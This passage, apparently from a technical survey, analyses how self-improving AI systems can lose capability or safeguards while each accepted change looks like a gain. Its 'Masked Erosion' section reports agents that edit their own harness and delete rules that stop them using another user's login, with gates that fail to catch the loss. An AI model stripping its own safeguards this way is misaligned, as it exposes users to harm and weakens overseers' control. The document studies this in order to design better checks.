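Suppose there are six tasks and the limit is 1,000 steps. Version 0 gets all six tasks right but idles for 1,001 steps before each answer, so its time-limited score is 0. Each update makes one slow answer immediate and replaces another with a wrong one.

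| Version | Fast correct answers | Slow correct answers | Wrong answers | Time-limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The same construction works for any even number of tasks. With 2k tasks, the time-limited score rises from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k. None of these programs is designed to fool the gate. An error budget wouldn't prevent the loss, because every gain the gate measures is real.

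Whether version 3 is worse than version 0 depends on why the limit is there. If the system controls a car's brakes, a late answer is useless, so version 3 is the best of the four. But if developers set the limit only to make testing cheaper, the system has lost half of what it could do. A coding agent could make a similar trade by giving up early on hard problems to finish more easy ones.

Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the short limit for routine tests and occasionally running a longer one. A limit of 2,000 steps would reveal the true scores of 6, 5, 4 and 3. If developers ran that test only after the third update, they would discover the loss late and need a saved copy of version 0 to reverse it. The longer test would still miss a program that idled for 2,001 steps. It is also unclear how quickly the true score could fall if the system adapted its changes to the schedule of longer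 tests.

### Safeguards that cover for one another

If two rules prevent the same mistake, a system can lose one of them without behaving any differently. So, Liu and Long (2026), in *Masked Erosion*, studied this in agents that edit the prompts and rules in their own harness. In one of their two environments, an agent uses notes containing login details. Some tasks contain a trap, a note with another user's working login. Four safeguards discourage the agent from using it:

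- Owner labels: each note names the user it belongs to.
- Matching: the agent uses a login from the notes only if it matches the one on record for its own user.
- Account check: after logging in, the agent checks whose account it is in.
- General warning: the agent must never act on another person's account.

So and colleagues measured how often the agent did harm with each of the 16 possible combinations of safeguards. They call a harness protected if the agent using it does harm in at most 5% of runs on the trap tasks. A protected harness's margin is the smallest number of safeguards whose removal would leave it unprotected.

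| Safeguards left | Runs with harm | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0% | 2 |
| Owner labels and matching | 0% | 2 |
| Owner labels | 0% | 1 |
| Account check and general warning | 5.8% | 0 |
| General warning | 16.7% | 0 |
| None | 69.2% | 0 |

The agent behaves as safely with only the owner labels as with all four safeguards. But deleting the labels too would raise the rate of harm from 0% to 69%.

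So and colleagues call a deletion masked if the harness is protected both before and after it. On trap tasks, masked deletions caused new harm in only 1.6% of runs, compared with 42.2% for deletions that left the harness unprotected. A typical test had 40 tasks, about four of them traps, so it would reveal the new harm from a masked deletion only about 6% of the time (1 − 0.984⁴).

So and colleagues then ran 411 improvement loops under ten different gate rules. In 393 loops, the proposed change in each round was to delete one randomly chosen safeguard. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the harness freely. The table compares four of the gates in the login environment, with six loops per gate. The last column shows how often the final harnesses did harm when the agent ran on a weaker model, Qwen3-30B.

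| The gate accepts a change if the new harness | Loops that lost protection | Average final margin | Harm with the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves more of the test tasks | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Also causes no new harm in 120 runs on trap tasks | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Solves more, and stays protected if any one safeguard is removed | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Passes the coin test on task success | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

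The 120 extra runs kept every harness safe with the original model, but most of the spare protection still disappeared. This mattered when a weaker model replaced the original, because the weaker model relied mainly on the owner labels, which some harnesses had lost. In another loop, the gate checked every trap task in its test and accepted three deletions. The final harness did harm in 2.5% of runs with the original model and 57.5% with the weaker one. With two stronger models, the lost safeguards made little difference.

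The coin test, which counts wins and losses on the tasks where the two versions differ, did best here because the deletions brought hardly any real gain. It rejected 96% of the deletions because their apparent gains could have been luck.

### When a larger test makes things worse

If a safeguard makes the agent fail some tasks, removing the safeguard raises the agent's score, and an accurate test will confirm the gain. In the second environment, a simulated computer service, the agent clears out old files and may delete some that are still in use. One safeguard makes it ask the owner first. On some tasks, So and colleagues made the owner stay silent, which caused the agent to fail.

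When this safeguard lowered task success by 15 percentage points, all six harnesses stayed protected with 20-task tests but lost protection with 40-task tests. A deletion that loses no tasks needs at least five wins to pass the coin test at the 5% level, because a fair coin lands heads five times in a row about 3% of the time. If the deletion wins 15% of tasks and loses none, its chance of getting at least five wins is 17% with 20 tasks and 74% with 40.

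With 120-task tests, the gate deleted even safeguards that lowered performance only slightly. When the safeguard lowered performance by 3 points, five of the six harnesses lost protection, compared with none under 40-task tests. At 8 points, the number was also five, compared with one under 40-task tests. This evidence is weaker because the larger tests drew repeatedly from a pool of only 60 ordinary tasks. Counting each task once would have reversed 4 of the 10 acceptances.

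Adding tasks helps a gate measure its score more accurately, but this protects a safeguard only if the score includes what the safeguard prevents. Developers could instead stop the system from editing the safeguards. In four loops with this restriction, all the safeguards survived, though one system added a tip discouraging extra account checks. In a separate experiment, an automatic prompt optimiser called GEPA left the login rules unchanged but rewrote other text in ways that encouraged the agent to use stored logins. The weaker model misused logins under two of the three final harnesses.

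Another remedy is to test each new harness with one safeguard removed at a time, as the gate in the third row of the table does. This gate kept every harness protected in both environments. But when the safeguards in the second environment were burdensome, the harnesses it produced had a task success rate 35 percentage points lower than those from the gate that checked only task success.

The experiments by So and colleagues don't show how often real systems would lose safeguards this way, because the researchers planted most of the deletions. Some models also avoid harm without written rules. In a privacy simulation, agents with no safeguards leaked nothing in 72 runs.

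### Spare ability

These experiments measured safeguards rather than intelligence, but the same reasoning should apply to any ability a system has in duplicate. Suppose a coding agent has two ways of searching a project's files, and either alone is enough to solve 60 of 100 test tasks. Deleting one leaves the score at 60, so a gate using the "never worse" rule accepts the change. If the shorter code also saves enough time to solve one more task, a "strictly better" gate accepts it too.

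Later, a new file system breaks the remaining search method and the agent's score falls to 20. With both methods, it would have stayed at 60. No change the gate accepted lowered the score, but the agent became easier to damage. This danger is greatest for abilities the system needs to repair itself. An agent with two ways to edit its own code can use one to fix the other.

Developers could make C include spare ability by also testing each version with one part switched off at a time. With ten parts, this would take 11 tests instead of one, and the system would have to keep duplicates that it might never need.

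### When a system outgrows its data

Self-modification can also weaken a system's ability to learn from data. In learning theory, a set of rules is learnable if some fixed number of examples, from any data source, is enough to find, with high probability, a rule almost as good as the best one in the set. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask when a self-modifying system keeps this guarantee.

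The answer depends on capacity, which they measure by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that the available rules can label in every possible way. For example, suppose a system sorts numbers into two groups using a polynomial, and adds a term whenever that improves its fit to the training data. With 100 terms, it can match any labels on 100 different numbers. If the labels were chosen by tossing a coin, its training accuracy would still rise to 100%, but its accuracy on new numbers labeled the same way would stay at 50%.

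Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that the guarantee still holds if and only if the capacity of all the rules the system could ever reach, taken together, has a fixed limit. Limiting each version separately isn't enough. A version with a single fixed rule has a capacity of 0, but a system that can switch between infinitely many such versions may be able to match any labels.

They also show how a system could destroy the guarantee by pursuing its own utility. If its utility includes a bonus for capacity, and it can always add capacity without fitting the data worse, it will do so without limit. Few designers would include such a bonus, but a system without one could still lose the guarantee if it kept expanding to fit its data better and nothing limited its size.

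Their remedy is a gate with two conditions:

1. The candidate's error rate on a separate set of examples must be lower than the incumbent's by at least 2ε + τ.
2. All the candidate's possible rules must belong to a family fixed in advance, whose capacity is limited according to the amount of training data.

Here ε is the largest likely gap between the measured and true error rates of any rule in the family, and τ is the improvement the developers want to guarantee. If ε is 2 percentage points and τ is 1 point, the measured error must fall by at least 5 points. Suppose it falls from 20% to 15%. The true error then falls from at least 18% to at most 17%, an improvement of at least 1 point.

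With high probability, this holds for every accepted change, so the gate satisfies the in-charge reading of monotonic improvement. It can use the same examples for every test without dividing an error budget, because ε covers every rule in the family at once. But progress must eventually stop. If the first version's error is 20% and the best rule in the family has 5%, the gate can accept at most 15 changes.

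The gate also needs a lot of data when the capacity limit K is high, because the number of examples is roughly proportional to K/ε². Ignoring constant factors, a limit of a million and an ε of 2 percentage points would require 2.5 billion examples. Testing each candidate on fresh tasks, as the Statistical Gödel Machine does, avoids this requirement and can still catch a change that makes performance worse. But it doesn't limit capacity, so it can't guarantee that the system will be able to learn well from a given amount of data later.

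Learning may still succeed without the guarantee. According to the paper, modern neural networks often do much better on new data than worst-case theory predicts. The paper's proofs also assume that the data always come from the same source, which may not be true of an agent whose changes affect the tasks it faces. And if the system can edit the gate, it may remove the capacity limit.

### More reliable answers, fewer solvable problems

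Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train reasoning models, has them attempt problems with checkable answers and reinforces the successful attempts. Researchers disagree about whether it narrows the range of problems models can solve while making them more reliable. They usually measure that range with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right.

Suppose the original model has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. On average, it solves 10 problems with one attempt each and more than 99 with 50 attempts each. After training, it always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the other 40. Its one-attempt score has risen from 10 to 60, but its 50-attempt score has fallen from over 99 to 60. A gate that allowed only one attempt per problem would accept the change without detecting the loss.

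Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern on several mathematics tests, though the differences were less extreme. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the original models overtook them when each was given tens or hundreds of attempts.

One reply is that many of the original model's successes don't show real ability. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) confirmed the reversal for a 32-billion-parameter model but found that the original model often reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. When only attempts with correct reasoning counted, the trained model did better, most clearly on competition problems published after the original model's training data ended.

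*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) adds that a model can find a numerical answer by guessing if it gets enough attempts. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including it. The paper proposes counting a problem as solved only if the model gets it right in at least a chosen share of its attempts. This changes the ranking of the training methods the paper compares.

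These objections weaken the claim that training destroys ability, but later work found both real gains and real losses. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked which problems a model could solve within 256 attempts. Training made some new problems solvable, but as it continued, more problems became unsolvable, so the total did not show the gains. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight sampled attempts raised the 256-attempt score above the original model's.

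According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the losses are mainly on problems that the original model solved only occasionally. The trained model settles into one way of answering, so an alternative that sometimes worked can disappear. This resembles masked erosion, because a test of the usual method doesn't show whether the alternatives remain.

The losses may not be inevitable. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues from a mathematical model that every first-attempt gain lowers pass@k, but in that model training only changes how often the system uses each of a fixed set of strategies, so the system can't discover new ones. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that the severity of the narrowing depends on the original model, the task and the length of training. It reports that one method, ProRL, kept expanding what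 a model could solve on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks but levelled off on others.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) separates two kinds of gain. Training makes an agent more efficient if the agent then solves a problem more reliably, and expands its capability if the agent then solves a problem that the original agent couldn't solve with any number of attempts. The second kind is hard to test because a model that gives every possible answer a tiny chance would eventually solve everything. Researchers therefore have to choose a limit on the number of attempts.

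The trained model is usually better for someone who wants one quick answer. But a self-improving system may generate hundreds of candidates and need only one good one, provided its gate can recognise it. A test of first-attempt accuracy could therefore show a gain and miss a loss in the system's ability to improve. Repeated rounds of training could then remove more and more of its rarely used solutions, as in Yampolskiy's account of errors that accumulate unnoticed. Checking 1,000 problems with 256 attempts each takes 256,000 attempts, so developers would probably do this only occasionally and keep the earlier weights in case they found a loss.

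## Improvement schedules that satisfy the requirement

An improvement schedule specifies when a system may change itself, what it must check first, and what it does after a bad change. Each of the seven schedules below keeps some quantity from falling, but for several, that quantity isn't the capability of the version in charge.

### Small steps

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by adjusting its policy. With a discount γ, a reward t steps in the future counts for γᵗ of its value, so when γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37%. The agent's performance, η(π), is the total discounted reward it can expect from policy π.

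The advantage A(s, a) is how much the agent would gain by taking action a once in state s and then returning to its current policy. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, use it to compare the current policy π with any new policy π′:

η(π′) = η(π) + Σ ρ′(s) · π′(a|s) · A(s, a), summed over all states s and actions a.

Here ρ′(s) is how often the new policy visits s, with later visits discounted, and π′(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a there. By the policy improvement theorem, performance can't fall if the average advantage of the new policy's actions is at least zero in every state.

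Policy iteration applies the theorem repeatedly. At each step, it computes the advantages for the current policy, then picks the action with the highest advantage in each state. With exact advantages, it can't get stuck at a local maximum, because a policy is already optimal if no action has a positive advantage in any state.

The coding agent with two file formats shows how this avoids a valley. Suppose the agent can choose a reader based on the format of the notes it finds. At first it writes in the old format and always uses the old reader, and it scores 50. The first update makes it use the new reader for notes in the new format, where it would score 60 instead of the 45 it would get with the old reader. It has no such notes yet, so its score stays at 50. But writing in the new format would now raise its score to 60, so the second update makes that switch.

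This works only if the agent can change its choice in one state without affecting the others, and knows the advantage of each action even in states it never visits. A neural network uses the same weights for many states and has little training data from states the agent rarely visits.

Suppose a delivery robot makes two changes based on how it currently drives. It takes a mountain road more often, which looks good because it currently drives slowly there. It also drives faster everywhere, which looks good because it currently hardly ever uses the mountain road. Together, the changes make it drive fast on the mountain road more often.

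Sham Kakade and John Langford's conservative policy iteration (2002) limits this danger by mixing the policies. The agent follows the proposed policy with probability α and the old one otherwise. The expected gain is proportional to α, but the possible harm from reaching different states is proportional to α², so a small enough α guarantees a gain. In the simplified form that Schulman and colleagues give, the gain is at least

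αG/(1 − γ) − 2εγα²/(1 − γ)².

G is the proposed policy's average advantage in the states the agent currently visits, and ε is the largest absolute value of its average advantage in any state. With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and G = 0.1, the guaranteed gain is 10α − 19,800α². This is largest, at about 0.0013, when α is about 0.00025, so the agent would follow the proposed policy in about one decision out of 4,000.

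Schulman and colleagues extend the bound to new policies that are not mixtures. They measure the change by total variation, which is half the sum of the changes in the actions' probabilities. An agent that chose between two tools equally often and now chooses them 60% and 40% of the time has changed by 0.1. If D is the largest such change in any state, then

η(π′) ≥ L(π′) − 4εγD²/(1 − γ)²,

where L(π′) is the performance predicted from the states the old policy visits, and ε is now the size of the largest advantage of any single action.

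This limits how far a policy can change in one update with a guaranteed gain. The old policy's own actions have an average advantage of zero in every state. Moving a probability of D from the worst action to the best can therefore raise the average by at most 2εD. The discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the predicted gain is at most 2εD/(1 − γ). It can exceed the penalty only if

D < (1 − γ)/(2γ).

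With γ = 0.99, the policy change D must be less than about 0.005 per update. This limit doesn't depend on ε, which cancels. If no advantage exceeds 1, the guaranteed gain is at most 200D − 39,600D², which is never more than about 0.25. An agent that always takes one action in some state would need about 200 updates to switch completely to another action. Even these figures assume the best case, in which every state the agent visits offers the largest possible gain.

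Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the steps their theory prescribes would be very small. Their practical method allows larger steps by limiting the average change in the policy over the states the agent visits, and it estimates the advantages from samples. The method trained simulated robots to swim and walk, and performance usually improved from one update to the next, but the method no longer guarantees improvement at every update.

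Later work recovered part of the guarantee. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) derives a bound from the average change in the policy instead of the largest, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) bounds the loss from one practical update in terms of the permitted change. The bound above similarly limits the true loss to 39,600D² if an update doesn't lower the predicted performance and no advantage exceeds 1. That is about 4 when D is 0.01 and 396 when D is 0.1. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total can't exceed 100, so a limit of 396 gives no protection.

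The bound is still used for language models. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) starts its analysis of how to train them from this bound, and *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) applies it to agents built on them. In both cases it protects only the expected reward, not abilities that the reward doesn't measure.

### Test a copy, then swap

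A system can make larger changes if it makes them to a copy and tests the copy before putting it in charge. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, learned this way by playing against itself. After every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far. If it won more than 55% of them, it replaced that network as the one that played the games used for training.

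A network needed at least 221 wins to pass the gate. If the games were independent, a network exactly as strong as the best one would pass about 2% of the time, and one that would win 52% of games in the long run would pass about 11% of the time. The gate would therefore reject most small improvements.

Training continued from the latest network even when that network failed the test. The test determined only which network generated the games, so a weaker network could still be trained further into one that later passed.

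This gate ensures that each new champion usually beats the previous one, but it may not keep general playing strength from falling. Suppose A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. The gate could replace C with B, B with A, and A with C, returning to the first player after three apparent improvements. Playing candidates against several earlier champions would make this less likely.

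*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that always used its latest network to play the training games, without first requiring it to beat an earlier one. AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games of Go against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. If the two programs were equally strong, AlphaZero would win at least 60 games only about 3% of the time.

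The match shows that a program can become very strong at Go without the gate. It doesn't show that removing the gate helped, because the two programs differed in other ways:

- AlphaGo Zero used rotated and reflected copies of each position, and AlphaZero did not.
- AlphaGo Zero's designers tuned its search settings automatically, while AlphaZero used the same settings for all its games.
- AlphaZero trained on batches of 4,096 positions, twice as many as AlphaGo Zero.

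The result also doesn't show that AlphaZero ever became weaker during training, or that it gained anything from doing so. Testing either claim would require training the same program with and without the gate and measuring its strength throughout. The stakes were also unusually low, since a weak player in a training game harms nobody. AlphaGo Zero's designers used the gate to keep the quality of the training games high.

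A gate's results also depend on the changes the system proposes. Cai and colleagues show that if each proposal has a probability P of being good enough, the chance of adopting a good enough one from N independent proposals is at most 1 − (1 − P)ᴺ. For 100 proposals, this limit is about 63% when P = 1% and about 10% when P = 0.1%.

They also construct a case in which a successful first update leaves the system unable to produce any further qualifying change. A gate that compares only current scores would accept that update, and the requirement would hold from then on because the system would no longer change.

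The schedule's main drawback is that developers have to run and test the copies, which takes more work if they want a guarantee that covers the whole series of swaps.

### Undo changes that do not pay off

If a system can't test a change separately, it can adopt the change, watch its effect and undo it if it doesn't help. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a method for a system that learns over a single lifetime and never restarts.

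Before each change, the system saves what it is about to alter and records the time and its total reward so far. At each later check, it works out its average reward per step since every surviving change. If R(t) is the total reward at time t, the average since a change at time v is

(R(t) − R(v))/(t − v).

These averages must rise from the oldest surviving change to the newest, and the average since the oldest change must exceed the average over the whole lifetime. If either condition fails, the system undoes the newest change and compares the rest again.

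Suppose a system checks its changes every 100 steps and makes a new one after each check. It earns 1 unit of reward per step until step 100, when it makes change A and starts earning 2. At step 200 it makes change B, and its reward drops to 1.5 per step.

| Check at step | Average since the start | Since A | Since B or C | Since D | Changes undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.50 | 2.00 | | | None |
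| 300 | 1.50 | 1.75 | B: 1.50 | | B |
| 400 | 1.60 | 1.80 | C: 1.90 | | None |
| 500 | 1.48 | 1.60 | C: 1.45 | D: 1.00 | D, then C |

C survives the check at step 400 even though it earns 1.9 per step and A alone earned 2. It survives because the average since A includes the 100 poor steps under B. The surviving changes therefore satisfy the rule, although the current version is worse than A.

D earns only 1 per step, so the system undoes it at step 500. C's average now includes the time under D and has dropped below A's, so the system undoes C too. This helps here because A was better than C. But if C had earned 3 per step and D had then earned nothing for 200 steps before the next check, the system would also have undone both. It could lose its best version unless it kept a copy elsewhere.

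Counting later results gives a change credit for what it makes possible. The agent could keep the new file format if it installed the new reader long enough before the next check. Frequent checks would remove the format before it could improve results, while infrequent checks leave bad changes in place for longer.

Schmidhuber and colleagues let the policy influence when the checks happen. This is useful if the system can predict when a change will start to help, but a bad change could delay the check that would undo it. A fixed schedule of checks that the system can't edit would prevent this.

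The method needs no separate test tasks, but the system's mistakes reduce its real performance, and undoing a change doesn't undo any damage it caused. It is also hard to tell whether a change caused a later success. If the environment becomes easier just after a change, the system may keep the change even though it did harm.

Current systems can check a change before deploying it and undo it afterwards. Cai and colleagues describe MOSS, which edits the source code of agents already in use. It tests changes against past failures, asks the user before deploying one, and restores the old version if the updated system fails its health checks. This protects against crashes more reliably than against small losses of ability, which health checks may not detect.

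### Search from an archive

A system can search for improvements from many versions while people use only the best one. It stores every working version, builds new ones from any of them, and periodically tests the most promising against the version in use. The Darwin Gödel Machine already keeps such an archive. This schedule also requires a new version to pass the test before deployment, which is meant to confine temporary losses of intelligence to the search.

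Putting the stored version with the highest score into service can still make the system worse. Suppose 80 stored agents each have a true success rate of 40%, and their measured scores vary with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. The highest score would be about 48% on average. If the version in service has a true success rate of 44%, replacing it with the top-scoring agent would lower the true success rate by 4 points.

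The system should therefore test its chosen candidate again on fresh tasks before deploying it, as the Statistical Gödel Machine does. Under the schedule 6a/(π²n²), where a is the total error budget, the error rate allowed on the nth test shrinks as n grows. If a search builds 800 versions and puts eight forward, a 5% budget allows the last test an error rate of about 0.0005, compared with about 0.00000005 if all 800 were tested for deployment.

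The archive preserves the best stored version, and the deployment test protects the version people use. Neither protects the versions that do the editing, so the schedule breaks the requirement if those versions also count as being in charge.

Most of the resources go to building, testing and isolating versions that never enter service. Storage usually takes a small share. A fault in a stored ancestor can also pass to the deployed version if the final test doesn't cover it.

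### A learner that does not get worse with more data

A system may also improve simply by collecting more data and training again. More data usually helps, but an ordinary learner can get worse.

Suppose 70% of messages are spam, and a learner has to guess whether the next one is spam without reading it. It predicts whichever kind has been more common so far, and "not spam" if there is a tie. After one message, it predicts "spam" with probability 0.7, so its expected error is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%. After two, it predicts "spam" only if both were spam, which has probability 0.49, so its expected error rises to 50.4%.

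| Messages seen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected error | 42.0% | 50.4% | 38.6% | 43.9% | 36.5% | 40.2% |

The error eventually approaches 30%, the lowest possible, but it rises with every second message. Breaking ties at random would fix this learner, but more complicated learners have no such simple fix. Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues note in *Monotone Learning* (2022) that the common nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the most similar example, can also get worse with more data.

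A learner is monotone if its expected error with m + 1 examples is never higher than with m, whatever the source of the data. A 1996 textbook included the conjecture that no monotone learner could also approach the lowest possible error for every source. Vladimir Pestov disproved this in 2021 for problems with two labels. Bousquet and colleagues then showed how to make any learner monotone if it sorts examples into a finite number of classes.

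Their method is a gate around the original learner. With two labels, it works as follows.

1. Divide the data into blocks of 1, 4, 16, 64 examples and so on, with one extra block at the end of the same size as the block before it.
2. At each stage, train a candidate on all the blocks so far and compare it with the incumbent on the next block.
3. Replace the incumbent only if the candidate makes fewer mistakes by a set margin.
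4. Use the extra block to check whether reversing all the final classifier's answers would work better.
5. With a small probability, ignore that check and decide at random whether to reverse the answers.

The last step makes the learner worse on purpose. Without it, any gate that can replace its incumbent would fail to be monotone in some cases. Suppose the incumbent has an error of 20%, the candidate has 30%, and the gate wrongly accepts the candidate 3% of the time. The expected error rises to 20.3%. More testing makes the rise smaller but can't eliminate it.

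The deliberate noise decreases enough to offset such mistakes. Its probability is 1/(2√n), where n is the size of the final block. When n grows from 64 to 256, the probability falls from 6.25% to about 3.1%. For a classifier with an error of 20%, this alone lowers the expected error from about 21.9% to 20.9%. The chance of switching to a worse candidate is also at most 3.1%. Choosing between the candidate's answers and their reverse keeps its expected error at or below 50%, so the risk of a wrong switch adds at most about 0.9 points to the expected error, which is less than the reduction in noise removes.

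This guarantee requires a lot of data. With 597 examples, the blocks contain 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 256, and the last candidate has learned from only the first 85. The method then ignores all further examples until it has 2,389. Just before that point, it trains the classifier on less than 4% of the data.

The margin is also large. With two labels and a test block of 256 examples, a candidate has to appear about 32 percentage points better than the incumbent to replace it. With 65,536 examples, the margin is about 2.3 points. A faster method may exist, since Bousquet and colleagues leave the best possible rate open.

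The expected error, averaged over all the training sets the learner could have received, never rises. In any one run, the method may still replace a good classifier with a worse one. For a system that people rely on, the probability that the classifier will get worse in the actual run may matter more than the average.

An earlier method, from *Making Learners (More) Monotone* (2019), addresses that probability by keeping the old model unless a statistical test shows that the new one is better. The paper proves that, with high probability, the error in an individual run never rises. According to *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), the method sometimes learned more slowly in experiments, and it was unclear whether a learner must always give up some speed to be monotone.

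These results don't contradict the theorems about U-shaped learning, because the task here is different. The learner only has to keep its average error from rising, and its examples are labelled and drawn at random from one source. A self-improving system that chooses or generates its own data would break that assumption about the examples. The proof also relies on counting every mistake equally, so it doesn't cover a system for which some mistakes are much worse than others.

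### Add and test small parts

Another way to avoid losing an ability is to leave the old code in place. In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016), Bas Steunebrink, Kristinn Thórisson and Jürgen Schmidhuber propose "experience-based AI", in which a system learns from experience which changes to keep instead of proving in advance that each change will help.

According to Steunebrink (2017), self-modifications should be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible. A coding agent following these rules might add a second way to search files while keeping the first. It would initially use the new method on only some tasks, record the results and remove the method if they were poor.

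The case for this approach rests on doubts about proofs. The Future of Life Institute quotes Steunebrink as saying "we cannot accurately describe the environment in all its complexity". A proof about a simplified environment may not apply when the system meets something its designers left out. The system can learn from such surprises through experience, but only after it meets them.

Adding a part can make an agent worse even if the old parts still work, because the agent may use the new part on tasks that only the old one can solve. Suppose the agent's old search method solves 90 of 100 tasks, and a new one solves 6 of the other 10. If the agent uses the new method on those 6 tasks and on 4 that the old method could solve, and fails 3 of the 4, it solves 93 in total. If it uses the new method on the same 6 tasks and on 12 that the old method could solve, and fails 8 of the 12, it solves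 only 88.

The skill libraries in *The Regression Tax* caused losses of this kind. An agent that keeps its old parts can therefore still do a task, but whether it does depends on how it chooses between parts.

Small changes make mistakes easier to trace and reverse. If one new part causes a loss, removing it may restore the old behaviour while keeping later gains, though this becomes harder once other parts depend on that part. The approach also preserves spare abilities and safeguards, which a gate based only on current performance might let the system delete.

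The system gets larger and slower as parts accumulate. It may also fail to reach designs that require replacing an old part completely, such as a memory format that every other part uses. Letting the system remove old parts would solve both problems, but it would then need a way to test whether anything still depended on them.

### Allow a limited dip

The last schedule allows some losses. Before the system starts on a risky improvement, developers record its current score M, set a capability floor F and choose a maximum number of changes k. The score of the version in charge may drop below M but not below F. If the score hasn't returned to M within k changes, the system restores the earlier version.

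If no single change can lower the score by more than d points, the system can't fall below the floor as long as

kd ≤ M − F.

With M = 60, F = 45 and d = 5, the system can make three changes. *Constrained Policy Optimization* gives a bound that limits d, although it can be too loose to help. Without such a limit, the system has to test each version against the floor F before using it.

Testing against a floor can take much less evidence than testing for improvement. By Hoeffding's inequality, if a candidate solves 60% of the test tasks, 67 independent tasks are enough to show at the 5% level that its true score is above 45%. Showing that it is above 59% would take about 15,000 tasks.

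The harder problem is choosing k. The explorer in Legg and Hutter's example earns 0.7 less per round than the other agent for 80 rounds, then slightly more. If a system switches to the explorer with a limit of k = 50 rounds, it loses 0.7 × 50 = 35 units of reward and then switches back, 30 rounds before the explorer would have started earning more. With k = 80, it would keep the explorer, which is the better agent.

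Developers often won't know how long recovery should take. If they set a short limit on recovery time, the system goes through dips without getting the benefit, while a long limit leaves it impaired for longer when a change fails.

If the old version can stay in charge during the dip, nobody has to accept a loss. Bousquet and colleagues apply the same idea to learners. Suppose a learner is guaranteed to do no worse at certain amounts of data, but may do worse in between. It can become monotone by ignoring extra examples until it reaches the next of those amounts. A dip in the version in charge is therefore worth considering only if the new version must learn while in charge or the system can't run both versions.

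### The schedules compared

| Schedule | What it keeps from falling | Build reading | In-charge reading | Best-kept reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps with exact advantages | Expected reward | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Small steps in practice | Nothing for certain, though each loss may have a limit | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Satisfied if old copies remain |
| Test a copy, then swap | True score on the test's tasks, up to the permitted chance of error | Can fail | Satisfied with high probability | Satisfied with high probability |
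| Undo changes that do not pay off | Order of the average rewards since each surviving change | Can fail | Can fail | Satisfied only if undone versions also remain |
| Search from an archive | Best stored version, and the version in service if it must pass a fresh test | Can fail | Satisfied with high probability | Satisfied |
| Monotone learner | Expected accuracy over all possible training sets | Can fail | Satisfied on average | Satisfied on average |
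| Add and test small parts | Abilities of the old parts when used alone | Can fail | Not guaranteed | Satisfied if the new parts can be removed |
| Allow a limited dip | The floor, and the score at the end of each attempt | Can fail | Can fail | Satisfied if the old copy remains |

Only small steps with exact advantages satisfy the build reading, and they need information that real systems rarely have. For the in-charge reading, the archive seems the best choice when copies take few resources and the test environment is secure. It protects the deployed version as well as testing only changes to the current version does, and it also allows losses during the search, which that method may not.

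Meeting the requirement depends largely on whether developers can safely store, run and test a copy of the AI. If no simulation is realistic enough to test a new version, as with the power grid, developers can keep the old version running and give the new one a small share of the decisions, much as in conservative policy iteration.

If the system makes 10,000 decisions a day and the new version handles 1% of them, the new version makes 100 a day. Developers would know the old version's success rate quite accurately from the other 9,900. By Hoeffding's inequality, an observed drop of 20 points would be statistically significant at the 5% level after 38 decisions, or less than half a day. An observed gain of 2 points would take about 3,750 decisions, or more than five weeks. This calculation assumes that one decision doesn't affect the next, which is doubtful for a power grid. If the new version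 is worse, overall performance falls slightly during the trial, so even this cautious method violates the in-charge reading.

If developers can store the old version of a system but can't run it alongside the new one, they can undo a bad change or allow a limited drop in intelligence. Either way, the system gets worse before they learn that the change was bad. They can limit how long the loss lasts by restoring the stored copy, as long as restoring it doesn't depend on the damaged version.

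If they can't store a copy either, a bad change may be permanent. A system that learns continuously from its surroundings might be in this position if its memory is too large to copy. It could still add small parts and remove the ones that fail, but only if it can separate them from the rest. Otherwise, the only ways to guarantee that it never gets worse are to stop it from changing or to show before each change that the requirement will hold. Showing this takes a proof, or a bound like the one on small steps, with reliable estimates of everything the bound depends on.
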